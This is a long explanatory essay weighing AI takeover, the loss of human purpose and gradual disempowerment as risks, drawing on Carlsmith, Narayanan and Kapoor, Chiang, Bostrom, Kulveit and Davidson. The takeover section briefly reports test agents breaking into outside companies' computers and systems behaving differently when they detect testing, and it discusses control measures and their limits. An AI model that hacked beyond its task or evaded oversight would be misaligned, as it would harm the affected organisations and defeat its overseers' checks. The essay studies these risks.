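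A takeover would also make the other two threats moot. If it killed everyone, nobody would be left to need a job or a purpose. If people survived, they could have jobs and purpose only as far as the AI systems in power allowed. Bales calls one form of this "incapacitation", in which people lose the ability to get food and shelter, form relationships and build meaningful lives. He distinguishes it from domination, where AI systems wrongfully control what people do, and from disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. A society could replace lost wages with a generous universal income and still face all three, because the income would not change what a misaligned system pursues.

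But job loss and the loss of meaning become irrelevant only if AI does take control. If the chance of that is 5 per cent, wages and purpose matter as much as before in the other 95 per cent of cases. So the ranking again depends on the time horizon and on how much of the risk people can remove.

Bales also finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and he calls the case for expecting this speculative. A less powerful system might control some people for a while without taking control of civilisation from humans. This is a difficulty for ranking takeover as the main risk, because the most radical forms best justify that ranking but have the least evidence behind them.

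### Would people notice in time?

Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Bengio and Hinton take the idea of an existential threat from AI seriously, but in 2023 LeCun called it "preposterously ridiculous". He expects progress to be gradual, with engineers making each generation of AI safer as they build it. In 2024 he compared demanding a way to control superhuman AI now to demanding safe transatlantic jets in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet engine.

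The researcher Ben Garfinkel made a related argument in 2020, which Carlsmith quotes. If progress is gradual and misalignment is a real problem, people should notice it in weak systems long before it becomes catastrophic, and hopefully they will stop building systems that keep failing in the same way. In 2026, agents under test broke into outside companies' computers, and these incidents might be early failures of this kind.

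Carlsmith agrees that such warnings are likely and valuable, but he doubts they will be enough. One reason is that developers may respond with a quick fix that removes the behaviour but leaves the goal that caused it. Warnings may also become rarer as systems improve, since a more capable system can better predict which behaviour people will detect. Developers might then believe they had solved the problem. Even if everyone knew the systems were unsafe, some companies or governments would use them anyway, which would pressure the rest to follow. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree on the danger by the 1980s, but emissions continued.

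These replies show a weakness in the comparison with jets. Engineers can learn from a crash where a design is faulty, and an aircraft flies the same way whether or not an inspector is on board. Bengio and colleagues report that some AI systems behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. But Carlsmith also gives examples that support LeCun's view. Nuclear accidents led several countries to build fewer reactors, and scientists have refrained from cloning humans. A frightening enough AI failure could lead to similar restraint.

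Gradual progress may also be fast. The AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise steeply within a few years, though without any sudden jump. Gradual progress therefore supports LeCun's argument only if it leaves enough time between the first serious warning and the first system that could take control.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason for thinking there will be time. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they deny that capability must turn into power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. They think people should limit how much power AI systems get rather than try to make arbitrarily powerful systems well-behaved.

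They expect this to be feasible because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Factories didn't get large gains from electricity until nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, and a misaligned system can do only limited damage in a hospital that hasn't connected it to anything.

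Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control AI systems with methods from other fields of engineering, such as audits, automatic cut-outs, and the security rule that no program gets more access than its task requires. They don't want a person to approve every action, because they think that person would end up approving actions without checking them, or the firm would lose business to a less careful rival. They also think markets often reward safety. The self-driving car company Waymo was cautious and now leads its industry, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and closed.

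The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals have been slow to buy AI tools that predict disease, but one survey found that 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without the hospital's involvement. The users who matter most for a takeover are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies face little regulation of how they use their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it works differently from other uses. This is a serious gap in a case against takeover risk, since weapons are among the most direct ways to take power.

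The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. The AI Futures Project thinks audits and restricted access are valuable while AI is close to human level, and might work forever if AI stayed there. It expects them to fail beyond that level, much as a good password stops an ordinary thief but not a foreign intelligence service. Intelligence agencies defend themselves against one another partly by making sure their own staff are loyal, and the equivalent for AI is alignment.

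So the dispute depends on how far AI can outperform people who have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a human partner can hardly improve on the machine's moves, but they think few important tasks are like this. As a test, they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because people are already close to the limit of what is possible. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed as good as forecasters could get, but researchers have since found amateurs who do better.

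If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about these tasks, people with AI tools could supervise AI systems indefinitely. But if more and more work turns out to resemble chess, human supervisors will add less and less, and safety will depend on the systems' own goals. Slow adoption so far does not settle which will happen. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* points out that a technology that has gradual effects at first may still turn out to be unlike earlier ones.

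### Losing control without a takeover

Some critics think talk of takeover directs attention to the wrong place. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025), a review of the assumptions behind existential risk from AI, recommends looking less at the worst possible outcome and more at how people build AI into society. People can lose control there too, by slowly coming to rely too heavily on AI. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, as opposed to the active loss of control in a takeover.

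Suppose a port buys AI systems from six suppliers to schedule its ships, cranes, lorries and customs checks. Each system does what its supplier intended. Ten years later, nobody at the port remembers how to run it by hand. One week the six schedules conflict, and food rots on the quay while the managers search for the cause. The managers have lost control of the port without any AI system gaining it.

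Chin and colleagues describe four ways to lose control, in their broad sense. People may be unable to set new goals, unable to see and correct what is happening, too weak to cope with a disturbance, or dependent on parts that work against one another. The port's managers have at least the last three problems. None of these failures requires a superintelligence, and Chin and colleagues think many have long been possible. They also suggest people might keep this broader kind of control even without direct control over AI systems.

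Passive loss of control is more plausible than a takeover because it requires neither misaligned goals nor a system that could defeat humanity. But it is often reversible, which makes it a weaker reason for ranking loss of control first. The port can hire people who know the work and practise running without the software one day a month. A whole society might find this much harder, especially if gradual disempowerment has also weakened the institutions that would have to act. Alignment would not be enough to prevent this kind of loss of control, since every system at the port worked as intended.

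## The case that losing human-made art and purpose is the main risk

Suppose the port trains enough people to run it by hand, its software never fails again, and every docker who lost a job gets a generous income for life. Nobody is poor and no machine is out of control. Some people think this world could still have lost what matters most, because people might have nothing left worth doing.

### Four losses

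People who worry about AI and meaning often treat four losses as one. Artists lose income, for example when an illustrator's clients can get a picture for a few cents. Audiences lose the knowledge that a person meant the work. A widower who hears a song about grief may care whether anybody grieved. Makers lose their reason to make things, like a man whose niece no longer needs his birthday songs. Everyone can lose the sense of being needed, including nurses and plumbers who never made any art.

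A remedy for one of these losses may do nothing for another.

| Loss | A generous income for life | Honest labels on machine-made work | Games and hobbies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' income | Replaces it | Help if buyers pay more for human work | Don't help |
| Audiences' knowledge that someone meant the work | Doesn't help | Restore it | Don't help |
| Makers' reason to make things | Gives them time but no reason | Help makers who want an audience | May be enough |
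| Everyone's sense of being needed | Doesn't help | Don't help | Help a little |

Job loss can also lead to a loss of meaning. Daniel Mügge, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, writes in Social Europe's *AI Is Threatening More Than Just Creative Jobs* (2024) that most musicians never succeed on Spotify and get by on teaching children the guitar or clarinet. If they can't make a living, the lessons disappear, and so does the idea that practising is worthwhile. Mügge thinks this matters because people make things to reach one another and to understand themselves. Someone who keeps a diary, for example, often finds out what she feels only by writing it down. He gives no figures, however, and more people could take up art if they have more free time for evening classes.

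### Art as a long series of choices

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) describes art as the result of many choices. A writer chooses almost every word, so a 10,000-word story takes roughly 10,000 choices. Someone who types a 100-word prompt has made about 100, and the AI system has to fill in the other 9,900. It can average the choices other writers have made, which gives a bland story, or imitate one writer, which gives a derivative one. Chiang thinks the small choices matter as much as the big ones. He doubts a thriller would be as entertaining if someone replaced every sentence with another that meant the same thing.

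The number of choices can't be all that matters, because a haiku has about a dozen words, far fewer than many prompts, and can still be art. The argument would be stronger if it were based on how much of the finished work a person chose, which is every word for the poet and none for the person who typed the prompt.

Chiang leaves some room for artists who use AI, though *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (2024), a reply to the essay, criticises him for leaving none. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 pictures with an early version of the image generator DALL-E to get 20 for an exhibition. Chiang accepts that a person with very fine control over such a program could deserve to be called an artist. But he doesn't expect companies to build programs for people like Miller, because these companies make their money by selling results that take little effort.

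Chiang's other argument is about intention. During the 2024 Olympics, Google showed an advertisement in which a father uses AI to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete, and withdrew it after viewers complained. A letter the girl wrote herself would probably have been like thousands of others, but it would have mattered to her and the athlete because she meant it. Similarly, "I'm sorry" is unoriginal, but it means a lot when the speaker is sincere. Chiang holds that ChatGPT has no feelings or desires, so it communicates nothing when it produces the same words. In a later talk, published by TU Dresden, he called art "a concentrated form of intention".

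The intention argument is more durable than Chiang's complaint that AI writing is bland. He called AI fiction terrible in 2024, but that complaint loses its force wherever the writing gets better. The intention argument still applies, because a letter the girl didn't write isn't from her, however eloquent it is. Chiang had not changed his mind a year later, when he told Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities in *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025) that he found it hard to imagine AI helping writers do good work.

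His view is also reassuring in one way. If a machine can't mean anything by a song, it can't fully replace the uncle who writes one, and his niece still has a reason to want his song. The loss happens only if audiences stop caring whether somebody meant a work, or can no longer tell whether anybody did. Experiments can test whether audiences care.

### Achievement when machines do the achieving

The philosopher John Danaher is more concerned with the people who make and do things. In 2021 he and Sven Nyholm argued that automation can open "achievement gaps", as Lucas Scripter (2026) explains in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* These gaps open when a person no longer plays a crucial part in producing something valuable. For example, a plant breeder might spend six years developing a wheat that resists a fungus. Then an AI system designs a better one overnight,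 and she plants the seeds it specifies. Farmers gain more than they did from her wheat, but she can't take much credit for it. Other philosophers have added "striving gaps", because she also no longer spends years working towards a new wheat.

Danaher thinks that "work is bad for most people most of the time", since it involves bosses, little freedom and long hours, and that people could achieve more in their own time without it. He therefore doesn't conclude that people should keep their jobs. He worries that AI may also cut them off from moral and intellectual pursuits. The breeder, for example, could retire happily to study mosses, unless machines had already found out everything she might have discovered about them.

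Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, has felt this dread about his own work since ChatGPT appeared. Only one person can be the first to prove a theorem, so machines could leave people with nothing to discover first. But in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman decides that being first isn't what matters. If aliens turned out to have found penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, Fleming's life would be no worse, because he still saved all those people.

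He takes the loss of service, meaning work that meets other people's needs, more seriously. He thinks such work is good in itself and that a world without it would lack something. Yet he finds it narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it deprives someone of the chance to be a hero. He compares the loss to the dying dialects of Val Camonica, an Italian valley, which had separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts. Grieving for the dialects is reasonable, but even the old people don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

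### Jobs gone, then hobbies

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) assumes that people build superintelligence safely, use it well, and reach a "solved world" where no practical task needs human effort. He then asks what would give their lives meaning.

Bostrom's answer depends on how much human activity machines have made redundant. In what he calls shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs. According to Matthew Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, Bostrom considers this problem "relatively superficial". A society could solve it with a leisure culture, which would teach people to enjoy sport, nature, art and conversation, much as schools now prepare them for work.

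Deep redundancy is a harder problem because leisure pursuits lose their point too. Bostrom imagines tiny robots that keep people fit while they sleep, and brain editing that gives them knowledge without study. A woman who swims for her health would lose that reason to swim. She might carry on because she likes the water, but few people would study Portuguese if they could wake up speaking it. Even raising children might lose its point. If a robot never lost patience with a child, a parent who sometimes did would be selfish to insist on doing the job. Lederman isn't convinced by the parenting example, since small acts of care may be worth more from someone who loves the child, even if a robot would do them better.

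Bostrom is optimistic overall. He expects life in a solved world to be full of pleasure and beauty, and AI could give people what he calls "artificial purpose" by setting them challenges that use their abilities. He also questions the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life has to produce something good, since it may be enough to love and appreciate the good that already exists.

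Hammerton objects that Bostrom never works out how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning, which we would need to know to judge whether such a life is better than ours. He also expects many readers to consider deep redundancy a low priority for now. It requires much more than AI that can do every job, since a society could automate all its offices and factories and still have no way to teach someone Portuguese without study.

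### A problem that success would not solve

Soenke Ziesche says in the Ikigai Podcast's *The Impact of AI on Ikigai With Dr. Soenke Ziesche* that he coined the term "ikigai risk" for the loss of purpose. He wanted a third category beside extinction and extreme suffering, because people could escape both and still have no reason to get up in the morning. *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI*, which he wrote with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, brought the idea into AI ethics. Yampolskiy also discussed it on Lex Fridman's podcast, as the philosophy site IAI mentions.

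Ziesche reached this view through research on how people spend their days. Researchers in this field divide time into personal care, work or study, home and family, and free time. He expects technology to reduce the time people spend on work and home and to increase their free time, but people may find their purpose in the activities that shrink.

Jon Cheney, a software executive, wrote in a May 2026 opinion piece for Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, that the greatest risk of AI is the loss of meaning, and that worry about jobs distracts people from it. He thinks people who are provided for but no longer have to create, decide or contribute will lose their motivation, and that society will then break down. Cheney supports AI and recommends that people learn to create with it. He has a commercial interest in this remedy because he founded an institute that trains organisations to use AI. He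 also offers no evidence that people lose motivation when others provide for them.

Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, has said he worries more about purpose and meaning than about the economics, according to unofficial notes published by Stellar Moments. Stellar Moments also reports that he told a panel in Davos in January 2026 that sharing out the wealth might be easier to solve than the loss of meaning. The Davos remark compares how hard the problems are to solve, not how much harm they would do. Hassabis remains optimistic because people already devote themselves to art and extreme sports.

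The main reason to rank the loss of purpose first is that it could happen even in a rich, safe and well-governed world. *Obsolescence without hostility* argues that AI could erode meaning without conflict, coercion or displacement, because what people do would no longer make a difference. Neither higher taxes on the owners of machines nor perfectly obedient AI would prevent that.

Progress on job loss and AI takeover could make a loss of purpose more likely. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that people solve both problems, and a 60 per cent chance that a world which has solved them loses its sense of purpose. The chance of solving both and then losing purpose is 30 per cent. If better policy raises the first figure to 90 per cent, that chance rises to 54 per cent. The other two problems are still worth solving, because nearly everybody would rather live in a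 rich world with too little to do than in one that machines had seized.

Even if the loss of meaning would remain after every other problem was solved, the harm could still be small. People in a well-governed world would also keep the power to change course, which they would not have after a takeover. For instance, they could ban machine-made songs with little harm to anyone's health or safety. Restoring the sense of being needed would be much more harmful, since a society that wanted to make its doctors needed again would have to withhold better treatment from the sick.

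### Are games enough?

In the 1970s the Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits argued that games could give people a purpose even if nobody had to work. He defined them as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. A machine that holes every shot is no use to her either, because she wants to make the shots herself.

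Lederman accepts the argument but prefers to call these activities "artificial projects", since the definition also covers learning a piano piece or running a marathon. He points out that nobody gave up the high jump when aircraft arrived, and that chess is more popular than ever although computers beat every player. One reader commented that people watch the high jump to see a human jump, whereas with art they want the finished work. Lederman replied that people might come to value the human activity in art too.

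His own example of polar exploration shows a limit. Robert Falcon Scott and Roald Amundsen chose to race to the South Pole, and nobody urgently needed them to, so their journeys fit Suits's definition. But when Scott arrived a month after Amundsen, he called it an "awful place" because he would not have the reward of being first. Machines could spoil projects whose point is to be first or best of all, but not those whose point is to be the best among people or to improve on last year.

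Games also do less than work to make people feel needed. Patients now need a nurse whether or not anyone has agreed to do without machines. A choir short of altos needs another singer, and a five-a-side team needs a fifth player, but only because the members have agreed not to use a machine, and the person who joins knows this.

Scripter gives another reason to doubt that games and hobbies can replace work, at least for people who have already built their lives around it. He thinks meaning builds up over a lifetime, so a fifty-year-old joiner who loses her trade after thirty years can't simply replace it with tennis. She may also feel like a failure as long as most of her neighbours still have jobs. Scripter does accept that people can find meaning outside paid work, and that a different society might care much less about jobs.

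This reply is convincing about the transition but much less so about what comes after. Bostrom argues that the harms of unemployment may not apply in a world where nobody has worked for a long time, and Lederman expects the next generation to know how to live in such a world. If they are right, the loss might be severe for the adults who live through the change but fade in later generations. The problem would then be urgent but temporary, so people who give great weight to the distant future would rank it low.

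### What photography did to painting

After Louis Daguerre's photographic process became public in 1839, photographers took over much of the trade in small painted portraits. Painting survived, and photography became an art in its own right. Many people expect the same to happen with AI.

Chiang thinks early photography didn't look like art because it seemed to involve only setting up the camera and starting the exposure. Over time people discovered how many choices a photographer makes, which is why anyone can tell a professional's pictures from an amateur's. He doubts the same will happen with image generators, because a painter makes far more choices than a prompt of a few hundred words can hold. But this is an objection to short prompts rather than to AI. Most people want a camera that works at the press of a button, yet manufacturers still make complicated ones for professionals. Developers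 may likewise make more complicated image generators for professionals.

A more serious difference is that AI can do more of an artist's work than a camera could. Photography cost some portrait painters their income, but a camera could only record what was in front of it, so painters could still paint dreams, gods and battles that no photographer had seen. An AI system that can make any kind of picture on request leaves them no subject of their own. The history of photography is therefore a good precedent only for machines that take over part of an art.

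### A worry for comfortable people?

Another reader of Lederman's essay complained that it took food, shelter and safety for granted. Lederman agreed that who gets the gains from AI is the more important question, but he had only wanted to ask whether life would be good in the best case. He also admits that his reverence for achievement comes from his own culture, professional America, and that many people hate their jobs. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote online that he had quit his job, cycled to Tibet and back, and taken up "lying flat", which meant reading philosophy and doing as he pleased. Many overworked young Chinese people admired him.

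But poorer people suffer from a loss of meaning too. Scripter cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who studied "deaths of despair" in the American working class. They found that jobs supported the customs and routines of working-class life, and that marriages and communities weakened when the jobs went. They attribute the despair more to the loss of meaning, dignity and pride than to the loss of money. The sociologist Hartmut Rosa says that people who depend on welfare come to see themselves as freeloaders.

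Case and Deaton's findings are evidence against the claim that only comfortable people care about meaning, but they don't support ranking the loss of meaning above job loss. The people they studied had lost work while others around them kept theirs, and many had lost income too. Their despair is a reason to fear job loss more, and weak evidence about a rich world where nobody has to work.

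## The case that all three are one process of replacing people

The workers Case and Deaton studied lost pay, standing and purpose after employers stopped needing them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that something similar could happen to nearly everyone. They trace it to a single cause, machines outcompeting people at almost everything society relies on people for, including labour, decisions, art and companionship.

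A machine is more competitive than a person if whoever uses the machine does better than whoever relies on the person. Competition can then lead to people being replaced even if nobody wants them gone. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* gives the example of a hammer manufacturer who likes his workers and has known their families for years. When a competitor buys robots that make cheaper hammers, he has to buy robots too or close, because most customers don't care who made their hammer. A general whose enemy lets AI make decisions in battle is under the same pressure.

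### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by acts such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. As the systems come to need people less, both kinds of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
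4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them go wrong together, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

Implicit control is the influence people have over an institution because it needs their work. Suppose a town owns its bus company. Passengers can stop buying tickets and residents can vote out the council, which are both forms of explicit control. But the company also needs drivers, so it has to pay them enough to live on. If a manager sends out a bus with bad brakes, the driver may refuse to take it or may tell the local paper. Nobody designed this safeguard, and the town may not notice it until self-driving buses have removed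 it. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate implicit control because they have never seen a society without it.

People can also lose explicit control while the formal procedure stays the same. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND describes three ways this could happen. Suppose seven councillors have to choose one of forty sites for a school. They might let an AI system choose, or give AI systems seats on the committee. Or they might keep all seven votes but see only the three sites that an AI system has picked. Boudreaux considers the last the most subtle, because the councillors never learn about the other thirty-seven.

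The claim that society now serves people fairly well is disputable. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the argument depends on how well society serves people, because they need working institutions to correct anything that goes wrong. If those institutions are already weak, people have less to lose, but they are also less able to defend themselves. This doesn't refute the argument, because a state that already serves its citizens badly can still get worse.

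It is harder to show that this process would end in a permanent catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions and keep the means to change them later. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A town that can rehire bus drivers hasn't reached that point, though the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell told CBS News that people lose skills once AI agents use those skills for them.

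### Richer people in a much larger economy

People influence an economy by working and buying things. Most people can buy things only because they earn wages, so if machines take over paid work and wages collapse, people lose influence as workers and then as customers.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People get richer, but the rest of the economy grows so much faster that their spending hardly affects what is produced. To use invented figures, suppose people account for 90 of the 100 units spent in an economy, and some decades later for 180 of 10,000. Their spending has doubled, but it is now less than 2 per cent of the total, so firms have little reason to consider them when deciding what to build. Rising living standards could hide this change for years.

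In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer get what they need. Machines and people both use land, energy and raw materials, and richer buyers can outbid poorer ones. Suppose a household spends 5 per cent of its income on electricity. If its income doubles but AI-run firms bid up the price of electricity fortyfold, the same amount costs all of its new income. Redistribution would protect people only if it kept pace with prices.

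Relative disempowerment may not be bad in itself. Hardly anyone today has a measurable influence on the world economy, and many people without it live well. The danger is that people with 2 per cent of the spending power would find it hard to resist if the other 98 per cent went towards buying up their land.

This process could begin before any machine can do a whole job. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI systems. For example, a publisher's staff might let a chatbot judge manuscripts, and it might favour novels that none of them would have chosen. The publisher may still outcompete its rivals if its staff get through ten times as many manuscripts. The chatbot's choices would then shape what the public can read, even though every publisher still employs people.

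### Culture that can do without people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. People copy songs, customs and beliefs from one another and change them, and some spread further than others. The printing press made copying cheaper, but only people could write pamphlets or believe them. AI systems can write a pamphlet, recommend it, discuss it and rewrite it for each reader.

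Cultures have needed people to carry them on, which has limited how harmful they can become. The Shakers, an American religious sect, required celibacy, so they had to rely on converts and adopted children, and almost none are left. If AI systems produce and spread most culture, a belief could flourish even while it ruined the people who held it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson rejects much of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* but considers this one of its great points.

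Under relative disempowerment in culture, people would still have plenty to enjoy, perhaps including better films and songs than ever. But AI systems would make most of these works and have more influence than people over which customs and ideas came next. Companionship matters as much as art, because a teenager who talks to an AI companion every night picks up its jokes and opinions, and her friends influence her less. Under absolute disempowerment, culture would become harmful to people, for instance if it persuaded them to give up their rights or to accept that machines deserve to replace them.

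Some incentives for harmful culture already exist. Social media rewards posts that hold people's attention, whether or not those people are glad afterwards. A person who writes clickbait gets tired and may be ashamed of the work, but a company with enough AI systems can test a million headlines overnight.

### How pressure spreads

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could use one system to correct another for long, for example by passing laws that reserve jobs for humans. Firms that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying, and on advertisements and films that make replacement look normal. If this works, they replace more people and have more money for the next campaign. Meanwhile, the government comes to depend on their taxes. Kulveit told CBS News that states need citizens to pay taxes and fight in armies, and that states without this need are less likely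 to be democratic. Some writers call this the "intelligence curse", by analogy with countries that live off oil.

How much harm this does depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and every point they lose anywhere leads them to lose half a point somewhere else. Their losses are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which add up to 20. If each lost point leads to the loss of another nine-tenths of a point, the total is 100. If it leads to the loss of a full point or more, the losses continue until something else stops them. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect feedback but don't estimate its strength, so their argument doesn't establish which case applies.

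In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička makes the more basic objection that all the feedback in such scenarios makes things worse and none of it slows the process. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he thinks is unlike most of history. He expects people to act on what they believe is coming, as savers who think a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. If workers expect machines to make them powerless, they may organise long before it happens.

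This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. But a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so resistance has to come early, when the danger is least visible. Jedlička also doesn't assume resistance will end well, because he thinks some of the most serious disruptions may come from how people react to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from AI itself.

### Davidson's reply

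Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that some will still own the machines and can have superhuman AI invest their money. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, more and more copies will compete for work until their wages cover only their computing power, leaving them nothing to save. If that doesn't happen, governments can tax the AI systems' income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

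He makes a similar argument about culture. Machines may supply most of it, but people with money will still choose what to buy. Someone addicted to machine-made videos will visibly do badly, while someone who chooses things that are good for her will do well, and others will copy her.

In politics, Davidson agrees that states may neglect citizens whose labour they don't need. But presidents and company directors would still be in charge, so the result would be power concentration. He can't see how the dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies would all lose power if their AI advisers were honest and could warn them. If the advisers were dishonest and these people did lose power, the cause would be ordinary misalignment. He guesses, without offering a calculation, that a scenario in which everyone loses power even though developers have solved alignment is ten times less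 likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Davidson also expects a slow process to leave time to respond. Millions of AI researchers, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person, could meanwhile work on alignment for years. He takes one version of the theory more seriously, in which AI systems don't seek power but don't quite serve their users either. Everyone has to use them to keep up with rivals, and they spend over 99 per cent of what they control on aims that no person shares. He thinks this version is coherent and may be plausible, but he isn't convinced.

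### What the authors answer

Kulveit replied under Davidson's post that he and Davidson mean different things by alignment. He thinks everyone could still lose power even if each AI system is aligned in the sense that it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He concedes that his scenario depends on misalignment if "aligned" means something far more demanding, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

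An organisation's AI may serve the organisation instead of the people who nominally run it. If a government's AI is loyal to the state, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it is loyal to the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the system's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, which include protecting its people.

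Kulveit's main answer on ownership is that property is secure only while a state enforces it. Davidson points out that this is already true. One of Kulveit's co-authors replies that someone who loses her savings today can still go to work, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If nobody can live on wages, everyone is as vulnerable as the pensioner.

Owners can also lose influence while they keep their property. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, gave the example of English aristocrats in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, they owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the wealth it created. Kulveit adds that the British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king now has little say in how the government spends it.

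These examples support the argument less than they seem to. A reader of Davidson's post objected that English kings didn't lose power gradually, since rebels beheaded Charles I and drove out James II. That history is closer to a violent takeover. The power that kings and aristocrats lost also went to other people, so the examples fit at least as well with Davidson's prediction that power will shift among humans.

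Kulveit's answer about culture is stronger. Davidson assumes that people know what they want and buy it, but Kulveit replies that culture largely forms those wants, so whoever produces most of the culture influences what people buy. He says that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence right-wing debate on American Twitter, although their operators have almost no money.

The reader who brought up the English kings said in reply that he thought the French court put up with Voltaire's hostile opinions because no writer on its side was as witty. Cheap AI could make wit plentiful, so people defending human interests might need only 1 per cent of total spending on content to make their content about as engaging as the rest. This would work only if there is a limit to how engaging anything can be, and if people prefer the message that favours them once both sides have reached that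 limit.

The authors also doubt that leaders would use their power to stop the process. One of them imagines a ruler who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting his AI do as it pleases afterwards. Every ruler who accepts such a deal puts pressure on rivals who care about the longer term. Competition could also lead firms to choose a misaligned system over a safe one that performs much worse.

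### How a small share becomes a large one

The dispute about ownership is partly about growth rates. Suppose AI systems control 1 per cent of the world's assets and people control the other 99 per cent. An AI system "controls" an asset here if the asset serves the system's ends, whoever owns it on paper. If AI-controlled assets grow at a yearly rate *a* and human assets at a lower rate *h*, the two will be equal after ln 99 / ln((1 + *a*) / (1 + *h*)) years. The growth rates in the table are invented.

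| AI-controlled assets grow by | Human assets grow by | Years until they are level | Human assets by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 5% a year | Never | |
| 10% a year | 5% a year | 99 | 124 times the starting amount |
| 30% a year | 5% a year | 21 to 22 | 2.9 times the starting amount |
| 10% a year | 0% | 48 | The same as at the start |

In the 99-year case, people's share of the world's assets falls to about half, though they become 124 times as rich. After another 99 years, their share is 1 per cent. If people's assets and AI systems' assets grow at the same rate, the AI share stays at 1 per cent for ever. Davidson expects something close to this, because people with AI advisers should earn the same returns as AI systems.

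Equal returns are not enough. If people and AI systems both earn 10 per cent a year, but people spend half their returns while AI systems reinvest everything, human assets grow by only 5 per cent a year and AI systems' assets match them after 99 years. Davidson suggests giving everyone money to invest and letting them spend only the interest. This would protect people's incomes from their own overspending, but if they spent all the interest, their assets wouldn't grow, as in the last row.

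Taxes could make up the difference. A 50 per cent tax on a 10 per cent return leaves AI-controlled assets growing by 5 per cent, so they never catch up. At a 30 per cent return, the same tax leaves them growing by 15 per cent, and they catch up in about half a century if people spend the revenue. If people invest it instead, the AI share settles at 40 per cent. All of this requires a government still able and willing to collect the tax.

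### How AI systems could come to hold assets

In every row of the table, AI systems already control 1 per cent of all assets, and it isn't clear how they would get that share. A legislature could let them own property and keep their wages. Davidson sees no competitive reason for this, since an owner who wants the highest return can let an AI system manage his money without giving it any. But people might come to sympathize with AI systems they talk to every day, and support such a law for the systems' sake.

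AI systems could hold assets through companies with no people in them if the law allowed such companies to own property, make profits and lobby the state. Davidson would want a human to be the ultimate owner unless there was strong evidence that the systems were deeply aligned. One of the authors adds that an AI-run company could blur the line between its own consumption and business investment, which would make it hard to tax.

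Davidson's argument that competition would leave AI systems with nothing to save also has a weakness, which he points out himself. It seems to imply that companies can never grow, because competition should reduce their revenue to their costs, but some companies earn more than their costs and use the surplus to build a lasting advantage. Davidson concedes that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, though he thinks they might come close.

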